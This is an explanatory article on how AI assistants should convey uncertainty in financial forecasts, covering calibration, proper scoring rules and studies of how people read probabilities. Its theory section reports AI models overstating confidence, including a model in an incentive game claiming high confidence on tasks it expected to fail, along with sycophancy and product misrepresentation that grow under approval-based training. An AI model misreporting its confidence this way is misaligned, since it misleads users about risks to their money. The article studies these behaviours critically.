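# How AI assistants should express uncertainty when users want reassurance about money

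## What a money forecast can say and what a worried user asks for

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude many questions about money, including whether to pay down a debt, whether savings will last through retirement, and whether an investment is safe. Some of these questions have answers that anyone could look up, but others call for a forecast. For those, the assistant has to express its uncertainty to someone who may be hoping for a particular answer. A typical case is a saver with $100,000 in a broad stock fund who writes, after a bad few weeks, "the market is down, tell me it will come back."

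An assistant that answers "yes" when a user asks whether their investments will recover is promising more than anyone can know. Broad stock markets have recovered from most of their falls, but the time this took has varied widely. The US market regained its early-2020 peak within about six months, while Japan's Nikkei index took 34 years to pass its 1989 peak. A recovery in ten years would not help a saver who needs the money next spring.

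"Nobody knows" is true, but it leaves out that the odds depend heavily on whether the saver will spend the money in a month or in twenty years. It also doesn't address the saver's worry, which is probably less about the market than about whether they will be all right. The assistant could settle part of that worry by asking when they need the money and what else they have to live on.

### How to state a forecast

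A complete forecast is a *forecast distribution*, the set of possible outcomes with the probability assigned to each. For the saver's fund a year from now, it might be a 10% chance of less than $85,000, a 25% chance of $85,000 to $100,000, a 55% chance of $100,000 to $135,000, and a 10% chance of more than $135,000. These numbers come from a deliberately simple model in which returns average 7% a year with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 18%. They illustrate the method and do not estimate any real market.

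Few people want the whole distribution, so forecasters often give a *range*, a low and a high value with a stated probability that the outcome will fall between them. Here, $85,000 to $135,000 is an 80% range. Statisticians call such a range a prediction interval. The probability matters as much as the two values. In a demonstration reply in OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT estimates that a cap on restaurant spending will save $150 to $250 a month but gives no probability. A user cannot tell whether savings outside that range would be slightly unlikely or extremely unlikely, and nobody could later check whether such ranges contain the actual savings as often as they should.

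*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an assistant gives 100 separate events a 70% chance each, about 70 should occur. If it gives an 80% range for each of 100 outcomes, about 80 of the ranges should contain the outcome. *Overconfidence* means stating probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, or ranges that are too narrow. An assistant is overconfident if it is right only 70 times in 100 when it says 90%, or if its 80% ranges contain only half of the outcomes. Calibration and overconfidence can be judged only over many forecasts. The simple model gives the saver's fund a 65% chance of a gain over the year. A loss would not prove that figure wrong, because it implies a loss in about one year in three.

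A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If a market rises in 65 years out of 100, someone who gives a 65% chance of a rise every January is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything specific about the year ahead. For many questions about markets, giving the base rate may be close to the best anyone can do, and it is still better than answering "yes" or "nobody knows".

### Spread of outcomes and doubt about the estimate

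Even if the 7% and the 18% are exactly right, the saver still faces a 35% chance of a loss over one year because market returns vary. This variation is the *spread of outcomes*, and further research would not remove it.

But the 7% is an estimate from past returns. With a standard deviation of 18%, even 81 independent years of data leave a standard error of 18/√81, or 2 percentage points, so the true average could easily be 5% or 9%. More data would reduce this *doubt about the estimate*, but the formula doesn't capture all of it, because the coming decades may not resemble the 81 years in the sample.

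Doubt about the estimate grows faster over time than the spread of returns. If returns are independent from year to year and measured as continuously compounded growth, so that years add up, then over T years the average gain is 7T percentage points, the spread is 18√T and the doubt is 2T. Over one month, the spread is about 5.2 points and the doubt is less than 0.2. Over thirty years, the spread is 99 points and the doubt is 60. An assistant can therefore almost ignore doubt about the estimate when someone asks about next month, but not when they ask about retirement.

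An error in the estimated average return can change a stated probability substantially. Under the simple model, the fund has an 89% chance of being worth more in ten years than it is now (regaining an old peak is less likely). If the true average return is 3%, two standard errors below the estimate, the chance falls to 70%. An assistant that reports only the 89% claims too much, even though its arithmetic is correct. It would do better to give the figure, state the assumption behind it and explain how much the figure changes if the assumption is wrong.

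### Four kinds of money question

How firmly an assistant should speak depends on how much anyone can know about the matter, and money questions differ enormously in this respect.

Some questions about money concern settled facts. When a worried depositor asks whether $180,000 in savings would be safe if the bank failed, the answer depends on a legal limit. In 2010, Congress made permanent a US deposit insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor, per insured bank and per ownership category. If the depositor has one ordinary account at an insured bank, the assistant can check the limit in force and reply, "Yes, the insurance covers all of it." This firm reassurance is accurate, and a *hedge* (a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably") would make the reply worse by suggesting a risk that hardly exists.

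An assistant can be equally firm about arithmetic. The monthly payment on a five-year, $20,000 loan at a fixed 6% is $386.66. If a borrower asks whether the payment will stay under $400, the assistant can simply say yes.

Firm answers about money often go wrong because the assistant lacks facts about the user. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, describes testing an AI model in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*. She told it that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. The model confidently told her she needed an S corporation, a form with some tax advantages. As she added details, it switched to recommending an LLC, another type of company. The finance professor Pawan Jain imagines a similar failure in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*. A chatbot tells a 63-year-old to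 claim her state pension now without finding out that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which can reverse the calculation. The business question involves no market risk, and a range of returns would not have helped either woman. The assistant needed to ask for the missing facts or explain how its answer depended on them.

Whether a retirement plan will last depends on returns, inflation and how long the retiree lives. No one can know these in advance, but people can estimate all three from past data. An assistant can give a probability that the plan will last, as long as it also conveys how uncertain that probability is.

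There are also prices that hardly anyone can forecast, such as a stock's price next month. The simple model gives even a broad fund only a 54% chance of rising over one month, because the average monthly gain of about 0.6 points is small compared with the spread of 5.2. A single company's shares usually vary more. "Nobody knows" is very nearly the right answer to whether the price will rise or fall. An assistant can still say how far it might move. The 80% range for the saver's $100,000 in the fund after one month runs from about $94,000 to $107,500.

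Real messages mix these kinds. "Can I afford to retire?" involves a pension rule, a household budget and a thirty-year forecast. If an assistant is equally cautious about all three, the user can't tell which parts it could have answered definitely. A *disclaimer*, a general warning such as "this is not financial advice", causes the same problem because assistants attach it both to answers about insured deposits and to answers about single stocks.

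### Reassurance about the outcome and about the plan

The saver asked for *reassurance about the outcome*, a statement that the hoped-for result will happen. An assistant can't honestly give that about a market recovery. *Reassurance about the plan* means showing the user that the plan would survive a bad result, or what changes would let it survive. Suppose the saver draws $30,000 a year from savings and holds $60,000 in cash besides the fund. The fund could then halve and stay down for two years without forcing a sale. The assistant can say this with confidence because it depends on arithmetic rather than a market forecast.

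Testing a plan still depends partly on a forecast, because someone has to decide how bad a result the plan should survive, and two years is a short wait compared with the Nikkei's. Some plans will fail the test. If the saver has no cash and needs $30,000 next spring, a further fall of 30% would raise that withdrawal from 30% of the fund to 43%. An accurate reply would include this and suggest something that would help, such as moving the $30,000 out of stocks now, although that money would then miss any rebound.

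Some users seem to want both comfort and candour. David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio quoted by Michigan Public, says reassurance that his financial plans look OK calms an anxiety that goes back to his parents' struggles with money. He also tells ChatGPT to stop when it starts praising all his ideas, a sign of *sycophancy*, which is an assistant's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear at the cost of accuracy. Kendrick is one man with solid finances, so his case cannot show how common either wish is.

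### How many people ask

OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions, financial planning and similar help. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) put total use at 1.2 billion people a week in November. Because one figure is monthly and the other weekly, they give only a rough idea of the share of users who ask for this help. OpenAI did not say how many of the 200 million wanted a forecast, or how many wanted a comforting one.

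The May figure accompanied a new feature that OpenAI launched on 15 May, which let US subscribers to its Pro plan connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT. The connection runs through Plaid, a company that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI extended the feature to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June and, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, began opening it to US users of the Free and Go plans on 2 October. Anthropic followed in November with a read-only version for paying US subscribers, according to *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026).

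Linked accounts give an assistant access to balances, transactions, investments and debts, which are many of the facts it needs to test a plan. They may not show a spouse's illness or a wish to retire early, and they contain no information about next month's prices. The danger for a user seeking reassurance is that an answer full of their own figures seems better informed about the future than it is. OpenAI says that a helpful financial answer should be clear about uncertainty and assumptions, and it worked with finance professionals to build an internal benchmark for grading the quality of answers.

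Outside the companies, the best-sourced survey is Gallup's. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those people, or between 13% and 14% of all adults, had used AI tools. Guidance-seekers whom Gallup classed as financially stressed, who have the least room for error, used AI somewhat more (21%) than the "financially fulfilled" (15%). Only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. According to Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, Gallup surveyed 5,075 people aged 21 and over from a randomly sampled panel in March and April 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole group. Gallup ran the study with Edward Jones, a firm that sells financial advice and has an interest in how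 people rate its rivals.

Other surveys give very different figures. JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*, a report written with banks in mind, found that 51% of 4,000 consumers had used AI for financial advice or information in a three-month period of 2025. "Information" is a broader term than "guidance", which may explain part of the gap. The topics were mostly routine, with 45% having asked about saving and 36% about investing in the stock market. According to a report from the bank TD, cited in Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, use rose from 10% to more than half in a single year. The figures for trust differ even more. BestMoney, a comparison site, reports that 82% of Americans trust AI for financial information and guidance, whereas Gallup found that only about three in ten have even some confidence in it. Gallup's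 figure is the one to use for the population because of how it sampled, but none of these surveys measures how often people ask for reassurance or whether they follow the reply.

Figures on losses call for even more caution. Pearl.com, a platform that sells professional services, surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2025, and 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) points out that respondents decided for themselves what counted as bad advice and that Pearl.com did not ask how they had lost the money. It also reports that 20% had ever acted on AI advice. If both percentages refer to the same people, nearly everyone who followed a chatbot lost money, which is hard to believe. Jain thinks the 19% is probably an undercount, because people report only the losses they notice and a poor tax decision can take years to surface.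 That is a fair point, but people may also overreport losses, since someone who took sensible advice before the market fell may blame the advice. In a Harris Poll survey for the personal-finance site NerdWallet, 29% of respondents with experience of chatbots said the chatbot had hurt their finances and 39% said it had helped. They also could not know how they would have fared without it.

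## Theory: when false confidence pays and which rewards favour honest odds

A saver who hopes for a recovery may prefer an adviser who promises one over an adviser who puts the chance of a gain at 65%. Whether the promise benefits the adviser depends mostly on what the saver can check and how soon.

### Why confidence passes for knowledge

Suppose someone asks two advisers whether a broad stock fund will rise next month. One gives a 54% chance and the other 90%. Anyone could get 54% from past data, so if both advisers are honest, the second must know something more. A listener who can't check either therefore has a sensible reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

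This habit is called the *confidence heuristic*. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that several stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. Confidence affected how knowledgeable the advisers seemed and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls the students thought each had made.

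That last effect makes the error hard to correct. If one adviser gives each of ten stocks a 60% chance of rising, another gives each a 90% chance, and six rise, both have predicted the right direction six times. The second was badly overconfident, but a listener who only counts hits will rate them equally, and one who relies on the heuristic may rate the second higher.

When people take confidence as a sign of expertise, an adviser who knows nothing can benefit from saying 90% instead of 54%, because it takes no more effort. Whether this works depends on the audience. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain.

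### What a client gains from being calmed

The confidence heuristic concerns people who want information. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) models anxious investors instead, to explain why so many pay for advice that, after fees, leaves them with less than a cheap index fund would. In the model, clients are too nervous to take risks alone and would otherwise leave their money in the bank. A trusted adviser makes the risk easier to bear, and clients pay for that relief.

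The client's satisfaction is expected wealth minus (a/2) times the variance of wealth, where a measures how much risk bothers the client when investing with that adviser. Trust lowers a. If stocks earn R more than the bank on average, with variance V, and the adviser charges a fee f, the client puts (R − f)/(aV) of their wealth into stocks.

In the simple model, the fund has an average return of 7% and a standard deviation of 18%. If the bank pays 3%, a is 2, and the fee is 1%, the highest this theory allows when R is 4%, the saver puts about $46,000 of the $100,000 into the fund. After the fee, the saver expects that money to earn about $1,390 a year more than it would in the bank. The added risk is as bad for the saver as losing half that amount, so the net gain is worth about $695 a year. The saver trails the market because of the fee but is still better off than with everything in the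 bank.

So reassurance can be valuable in itself, without a false forecast. In the basic version of the theory, clients already estimate the expected return correctly. They benefit because they take a worthwhile risk they would otherwise have avoided, and worry less while taking it. Gennaioli and colleagues accept that some trust may be illusory. They argue that even blind trust may leave clients better off than keeping their money in the bank, although it can also lead them to take too much risk.

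Their formulas also show how much false confidence is too much. If a is really 2 but a soothing adviser gets the saver to act as though it were 1, the saver puts about $93,000 into the fund. Compared with acting on the true value, this doubles the expected gain but quadruples the penalty for risk, so the gain and the penalty cancel exactly. A saver who underestimates the risk any further would do better to leave the money in the bank.

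A laboratory experiment in Weber, Germann and Loos's *Trust and Delegated Investing* supports the basic idea. Participants took substantially more risk with money managers who had returned more money to others in an earlier game, even when those managers charged more. The managers earned this trust through their past behaviour, without having to promise anything about returns.

In this theory, advisers have less incentive to be honest when clients have mistaken beliefs about returns. Managers charge a constant fraction of the return clients expect, and clients who expect more also invest more, so profit rises with the square of the expected return. A manager who knows a fashionable sector is overpriced still earns more by going along with clients' enthusiasm than by correcting it. A company that sells an assistant for a flat subscription doesn't charge this way, but it may still gain if users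 who hear what they hope for keep paying.

### When mistakes surface late

To see how delay changes the incentives, suppose a definite answer gets a rating of 1 now and a hedged answer gets 0.6. The definite answer is right with probability 0.7, and a wrong one loses 5 points if the user later notices the error.

If users notice 5% of errors, the definite answer is worth 1 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.925, much more than the hedge. If they notice every error, it is worth 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, less than the hedge. The two answers are equally good for the adviser when users notice about 27% of errors.

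By the same calculation, a definite answer that is right more than 92% of the time scores higher than the hedged one, even if users notice every mistake. An adviser therefore has no reason to hedge about whether insurance covers a $180,000 deposit.

Errors in forecasts about money tend to be hard to detect, which weakens the reward for giving honest odds. A mistake about a thirty-year retirement plan may take decades to show. "The market will come back" is even safer for the adviser, because it has no date and no fall in prices can prove it wrong. Users who do notice a loss may blame bad luck.

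*Preference training* can make the delay matter more. Developers train a model on people's choices between answers, usually through a reward model that predicts those choices. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) points out that developers optimise models for immediate user preference, so positive feedback can amplify sycophancy. If people choose between two answers on the day they read them, they can't yet have noticed any error in a ten-year forecast, so the share of errors noticed is zero and the definite answer keeps its full rating of 1.

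The example assumes that people rate hedged answers lower, which only experiments can settle. It also assumes that hedging does no harm later, but a vague answer could do real harm if it leads a frightened saver to sell at the bottom of the market.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also judge models on tests with known answers, where feedback is immediate but the marking can still reward false confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare these tests to exams that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

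Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers strictly right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is a confidence threshold, and stating this penalty in the question. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. To discourage answers that are less than 75% likely to be right, the test deducts 3 points for each error, and for a 90% threshold it deducts 9.

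In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tried this on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced GPT-5's errors but also cut its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a scoring scheme equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

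This marking scheme suits questions of fact, such as the deposit insurance limit, better than it suits forecasts. Someone who believes the fund has a 65% chance of a gain would have to either predict a gain or say nothing, but the saver needs to hear the 65%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong or abstention leaves out hedged answers.

### A penalty that honest odds minimise

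A *proper scoring rule* grades probability forecasts so that forecasters can expect their best score by stating their true beliefs. The Brier score, a common example, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the stated probability.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The penalty will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

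p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the smallest expected penalty.

The fund has a 65% chance of a gain over a year, so an adviser who reports 65% has an expected penalty of 0.2275. Reporting 95% raises it to 0.3175. Reporting either 50% or 80% raises it to 0.25, because understating the chance by 15 points is penalised as much as overstating it by 15 points, so an adviser graded this way gains nothing from hedging everything.

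Other penalties that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that gap, an honest report of 65% would have an expected penalty of 0.455, compared with 0.35 for claiming certainty. Under that rule, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best by reporting 100%.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) notes from earlier work that even a proper scoring rule can fail if the forecaster has a stake in the listener's decision. Suppose an assistant's reward combines the Brier penalty with a bonus for comforting the user, worth 0.4 times the stated chance of a gain. If the assistant's honest estimate is p, it scores highest by stating the chance q that minimises (q − p)² − 0.4q, which is q = p + 0.2. An assistant whose honest estimate was 65% would therefore score highest by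 reporting 85%. Adding a scoring rule to a reward that still rewards comfort will reduce the exaggeration but not remove it.

### Why calibration alone is not enough

The perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 65% chance of a rise every January has an average Brier penalty of 0.2275. Suppose a second forecaster can partly tell good years from bad, giving 85% in half the years and 45% in the other half, and that rises happen as often as predicted in each half. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but is far more useful to someone deciding when to invest. A calibration check would not distinguish the two forecasters, but the Brier score does, because the second has a lower average penalty of 0.1875.

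Someone with no such skill might still alternate between 85% and 45% to look well informed. Their average penalty would be 0.2675, which is higher than the penalty for always giving the base rate. The Brier score therefore rewards varying the forecast only when the forecaster knows enough to tell the cases apart.

Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a language model that assigns the same probability to every possible text. It would pass a basic calibration check despite having learned nothing about language.

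Calibrated probabilities also don't help a user who never sees them. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but states every answer as fact. The model's internal probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet a user who believes every answer will be wrong 30% of the time. A grade for honesty has to be based on the words and numbers the user sees.

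### Repeated dealings, track records and rivals

An adviser who expects to see a client again has a reputation to protect. Arghal and colleagues used a two-round game to test whether this makes formal scoring unnecessary. In each round, a user either does a task herself, which takes some effort, or pays an AI agent that may fail. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence. If hired, it collects its fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is.

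Honest reporting cannot last in this game. If users believed every report, they would blame each failure on bad luck, so the agent could falsely claim high confidence without penalty. If one failure would lose the user's trust and future business, a patient agent exaggerates on only some of the tasks it expects to fail, while a short-sighted one exaggerates on all of them. If the agent's reputation can survive a failure, even a patient agent exaggerates on all such tasks.

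The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when they asked it directly and by 19.2 points inside the game. They had built the incentive into the game, so these results don't measure how often commercial assistants face a similar one. But the user in the game was better protected than a saver, because she saw at once whether the agent had succeeded and could always do the task reliably herself.

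*Money Doctors* similarly finds that client loyalty can sustain pandering. When clients trust two managers equally, competition drives current profits to zero. A manager then loses nothing by buying the unfashionable, underpriced asset and building a record of good returns, so the two managers cannot both pander in equilibrium. When clients never leave, both managers can keep pandering if they are impatient enough or if luck makes past returns a poor guide to skill.

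Luck makes it hard to judge market forecasts. If an honest adviser gives a 65% chance of a gain each year and another always says 75%, the exaggeration raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.01, while chance moves the difference between their penalties by about 0.095 in a typical year. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take about 360 independent forecasts, or more than three centuries at one a year. Forecasting many stocks at once would help less than it seems to, because stocks tend to rise and fall together.

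Competition between advisers can help users who know how good each adviser is. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a user choosing among several AI systems with different biases can do nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned one. The result holds if some weighted mix of the systems' goals comes close to her own, and if she can work out how well each would serve her before choosing one. In the paper's example, medical assistants each favour a different drug company, and the biases cancel out.

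The biases of assistants that favoured different fund companies might cancel out in the same way. But if every assistant earned more by comforting its users, the assistants' biases would all point in the same direction, and combining them would not remove the part they shared.

Competition for immediate approval can make models less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama, also learned to predict the customers' comments. After this training, people preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14% but only 0.32 percentage points. The other model, Alibaba's Qwen, misrepresented products more often after training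 even though its sales hardly improved.

These customers chose as soon as they had read the pitches, whereas the user in Collina and colleagues' model knows how well each adviser would serve her. People choosing an assistant for retirement questions are much more like the customers, because they can easily compare answers long before they can compare how the advice turns out.

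## Experiments on how people read odds, ranges and charts of returns

A proper scoring rule measures only the accuracy of the probability an adviser states, but savers act on what they think it means. An assistant could report an honest 65% and still mislead someone who misunderstands it. Researchers have studied such misreadings for decades, mostly with weather forecasts, climate reports and simple gambles, and sometimes with real investments.

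Most of the investment experiments measure how much money people put into stocks after seeing a display. People also take more risk when a display hides the risk, so a larger share in stocks does not necessarily mean that they understood the display. To show that understanding has improved, researchers need a separate measure, such as how accurately people judge the chance of a loss.

### What people hear in "likely" and "unlikely"

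Much of the evidence on probability words comes from climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives such words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the IPCC intended, along with the lowest and highest values it could have meant. Some saw only the words describing probability, and others could also click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw numbers printed beside each of these words, either the IPCC's full range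 or a narrower range inside it.

Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading was 86% for "very likely" and 67% for "likely", both close to the IPCC's meaning. But individuals differed widely, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readings of the negative terms matched the IPCC's meaning less closely, with a median of 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

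In the simple model, a $100,000 fund has about a 2% chance of ending the year below $75,000. An assistant could correctly call this "very unlikely" under the IPCC's definition, but half of the people in this experiment would have taken that to mean a chance of one in three or more. The phrase could therefore frighten a worried saver whom the assistant meant to calm.

Double negatives may have added to the confusion, but they probably don't explain the whole result. The researchers had created them by reversing some of the original sentences, for example by stating that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. They found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

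Printing numbers beside the words reduced the share of best guesses outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still too high even though the sentence included the correct figure. The share of people who put at least one pair of words in the wrong order fell from 64% to 50%.

The table of definitions helped much less. Of the low-to-high ranges given by people with access to the table, 14% fell fully within the IPCC's limits, compared with 6% for people without it. These figures exclude "more likely than not", which the table did not define. A company that defines "likely" on a help page shouldn't expect users to apply that definition when they read its assistant's answers.

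A larger study found the same pattern outside the United States. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported results from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers doubled how often participants read the most extreme words correctly.

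Even then, only 40% of participants gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net. Budescu suggested to the reporters that some people could not keep their own views about the climate out of their answers, although the researchers had asked only what the IPCC meant. A saver already convinced that the market will crash might similarly adjust an assistant's 65% downwards.

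The width of the printed range also affects what people understand. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw the IPCC's full range for "very likely" gave low and high values 23 points apart, while those who saw a narrower range gave values 11 points apart. Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow the default range when the evidence allowed, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". An assistant could likewise write "likely (about 65%)" for a one-year gain.

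A number does not help much if the event is vague. The Illinois volunteers took "likely" to mean a significantly higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The researchers suspected this was partly because the first event was vague, although the sentences also differed in other ways. "The market will probably recover" is vague too, because it leaves open the date, what level counts as a recovery and whether to allow for inflation.

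More recent work suggests that people also disagree about hedges written by AI models. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer factual questions with different degrees of confidence. They then paid online workers to score how confident 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, with five workers scoring each sentence.

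The researchers kept only scores within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers gave at each confidence level. If everyone had scored like the careful workers, roughly two-thirds of the scores should have survived. Only 12,762 of 50,000 did, or about 26%, and only 1,622 sentences kept three or more scores. Some of this loss came from inattentive workers, including some who gave 100 to refusals to answer, so the figures don't measure how much careful readers disagree.

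### A 30% chance of what?

A percentage is less ambiguous than words, but it can still be unclear what it is a percentage of. For example, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow is about a single day, on which it will either rain or not. To make sense of the 30%, people have to imagine a larger group, which statisticians call the *reference class*, that the 30% is a share of. Meteorologists mean that it would rain on 3 out of 10 days with weather conditions like tomorrow's.

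Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time or on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose 30% of days, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and the most popular answer in each of those cities was 30% of the time.

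Some people interpreted the forecast in other ways, such as that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. People who had spent a larger share of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the correct answer (a correlation of 0.2).

Later American results were less encouraging than those from New York. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, led a study in which 450 college students answered questions about rain forecasts. Begley reports in *20% Chance of Rain, 100% Chance of Innumeracy* that only about half of people understand the forecast correctly. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) says others thought the forecast described the area the rain would cover or how long it would last.

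"A 30% chance of loss" is at least as easy to misread. A saver might think it means that they will lose 30% of their money, that they will lose money in 30% of months, or that 30% of investors will lose money. The rain studies did not test these readings, but arithmetic shows how large the errors could be. If the saver takes the fund's 35% chance of a loss over one year to mean a 35% loss, they are imagining an outcome that has about a 0.3% chance of happening. If they think it means the fund will lose money in 35% of months, they will be too optimistic, because it would fall in about 46% of them.

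Misreading a forecast doesn't always lead to a worse decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among people who had chosen the "days" interpretation of the forecast, 54% among those who had chosen "time" and 51% among those who had chosen "region". The misunderstanding made little difference because everyone was considering the same easy precaution. Someone deciding whether to sell their retirement fund has much more at stake, and the size of the possible loss matters as well as its chance.

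An assistant can prevent much of this confusion by saying which people or events a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He began saying instead that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, and his patients seemed more at ease. One doctor's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that a clearer statement can calm people without changing the odds.

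For the saver, the equivalent would be "the fund would lose value in about 7 out of 20 years like the coming one". The assistant should also say how large the losses might be, since the count covers only how often they occur.

### One-year and long-run charts of returns

A chart can show more of the forecast distribution than a sentence can, but its designer has to choose a period. In the simple model, the fund's chance of a loss falls from 35% over one year to about 2% over thirty, so a chart of one-year returns shows far more losses than a chart of thirty-year returns.

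The choice between showing one-year and long-term returns matters most to people who feel losses more strongly than equal gains and judge each year separately, which economists call *myopic loss aversion*. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, Benartzi and Thaler (1999) found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) report in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?* that these long-term charts, which showed simulated thirty-year returns, raised the share in stocks by 19 to 41 percentage points.

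Benartzi and Thaler also found that many people who turned down a series of bets accepted it once they saw the distribution of total winnings. If each bet is a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, one toss loses money half the time, but fifty tosses lose money overall less than 1% of the time. Few people could work that out in their heads, so in this case seeing the distribution may well have corrected a mistake.

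Urminsky's *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events* makes that explanation more plausible. Urminsky asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. They overestimated the probability of extreme results and underestimated the probability of moderately unusual ones. Experts did better than novices but made the same kind of error. With a chart of long-run results, people don't have to estimate these probabilities themselves.

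A long-run chart can also make people underestimate risk. Fifty tosses rarely lose money overall, but the largest possible loss rises from $100 on one toss to $5,000. In an experiment reported in *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, business graduate students judged gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times. They correctly saw that the spread of outcomes grew with more plays, but their sense of risk had little to do with that spread and depended more on how likely they thought a loss was. People who think this way will feel safer when they see a thirty-year chart, even if the amount they could lose has grown.

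The units also affect how wide a range looks. In the simple model, the 80% range for the fund's average growth over thirty years is about 2.8% to 11.2% a year, which looks reassuringly narrow. A saver who has to live on the money needs to see the same range in dollars, which is about $231,000 to $2.9 million.

A chart of simulated thirty-year returns can also leave out uncertainty about the estimated average return. If the true average were 3%, the chance of a loss over thirty years would be 18%, not the 2% shown in the chart. Someone who moves more money into stocks after seeing the chart may have overcome an excessive fear of short-term losses or become too confident about the long run, and the size of the move cannot show which.

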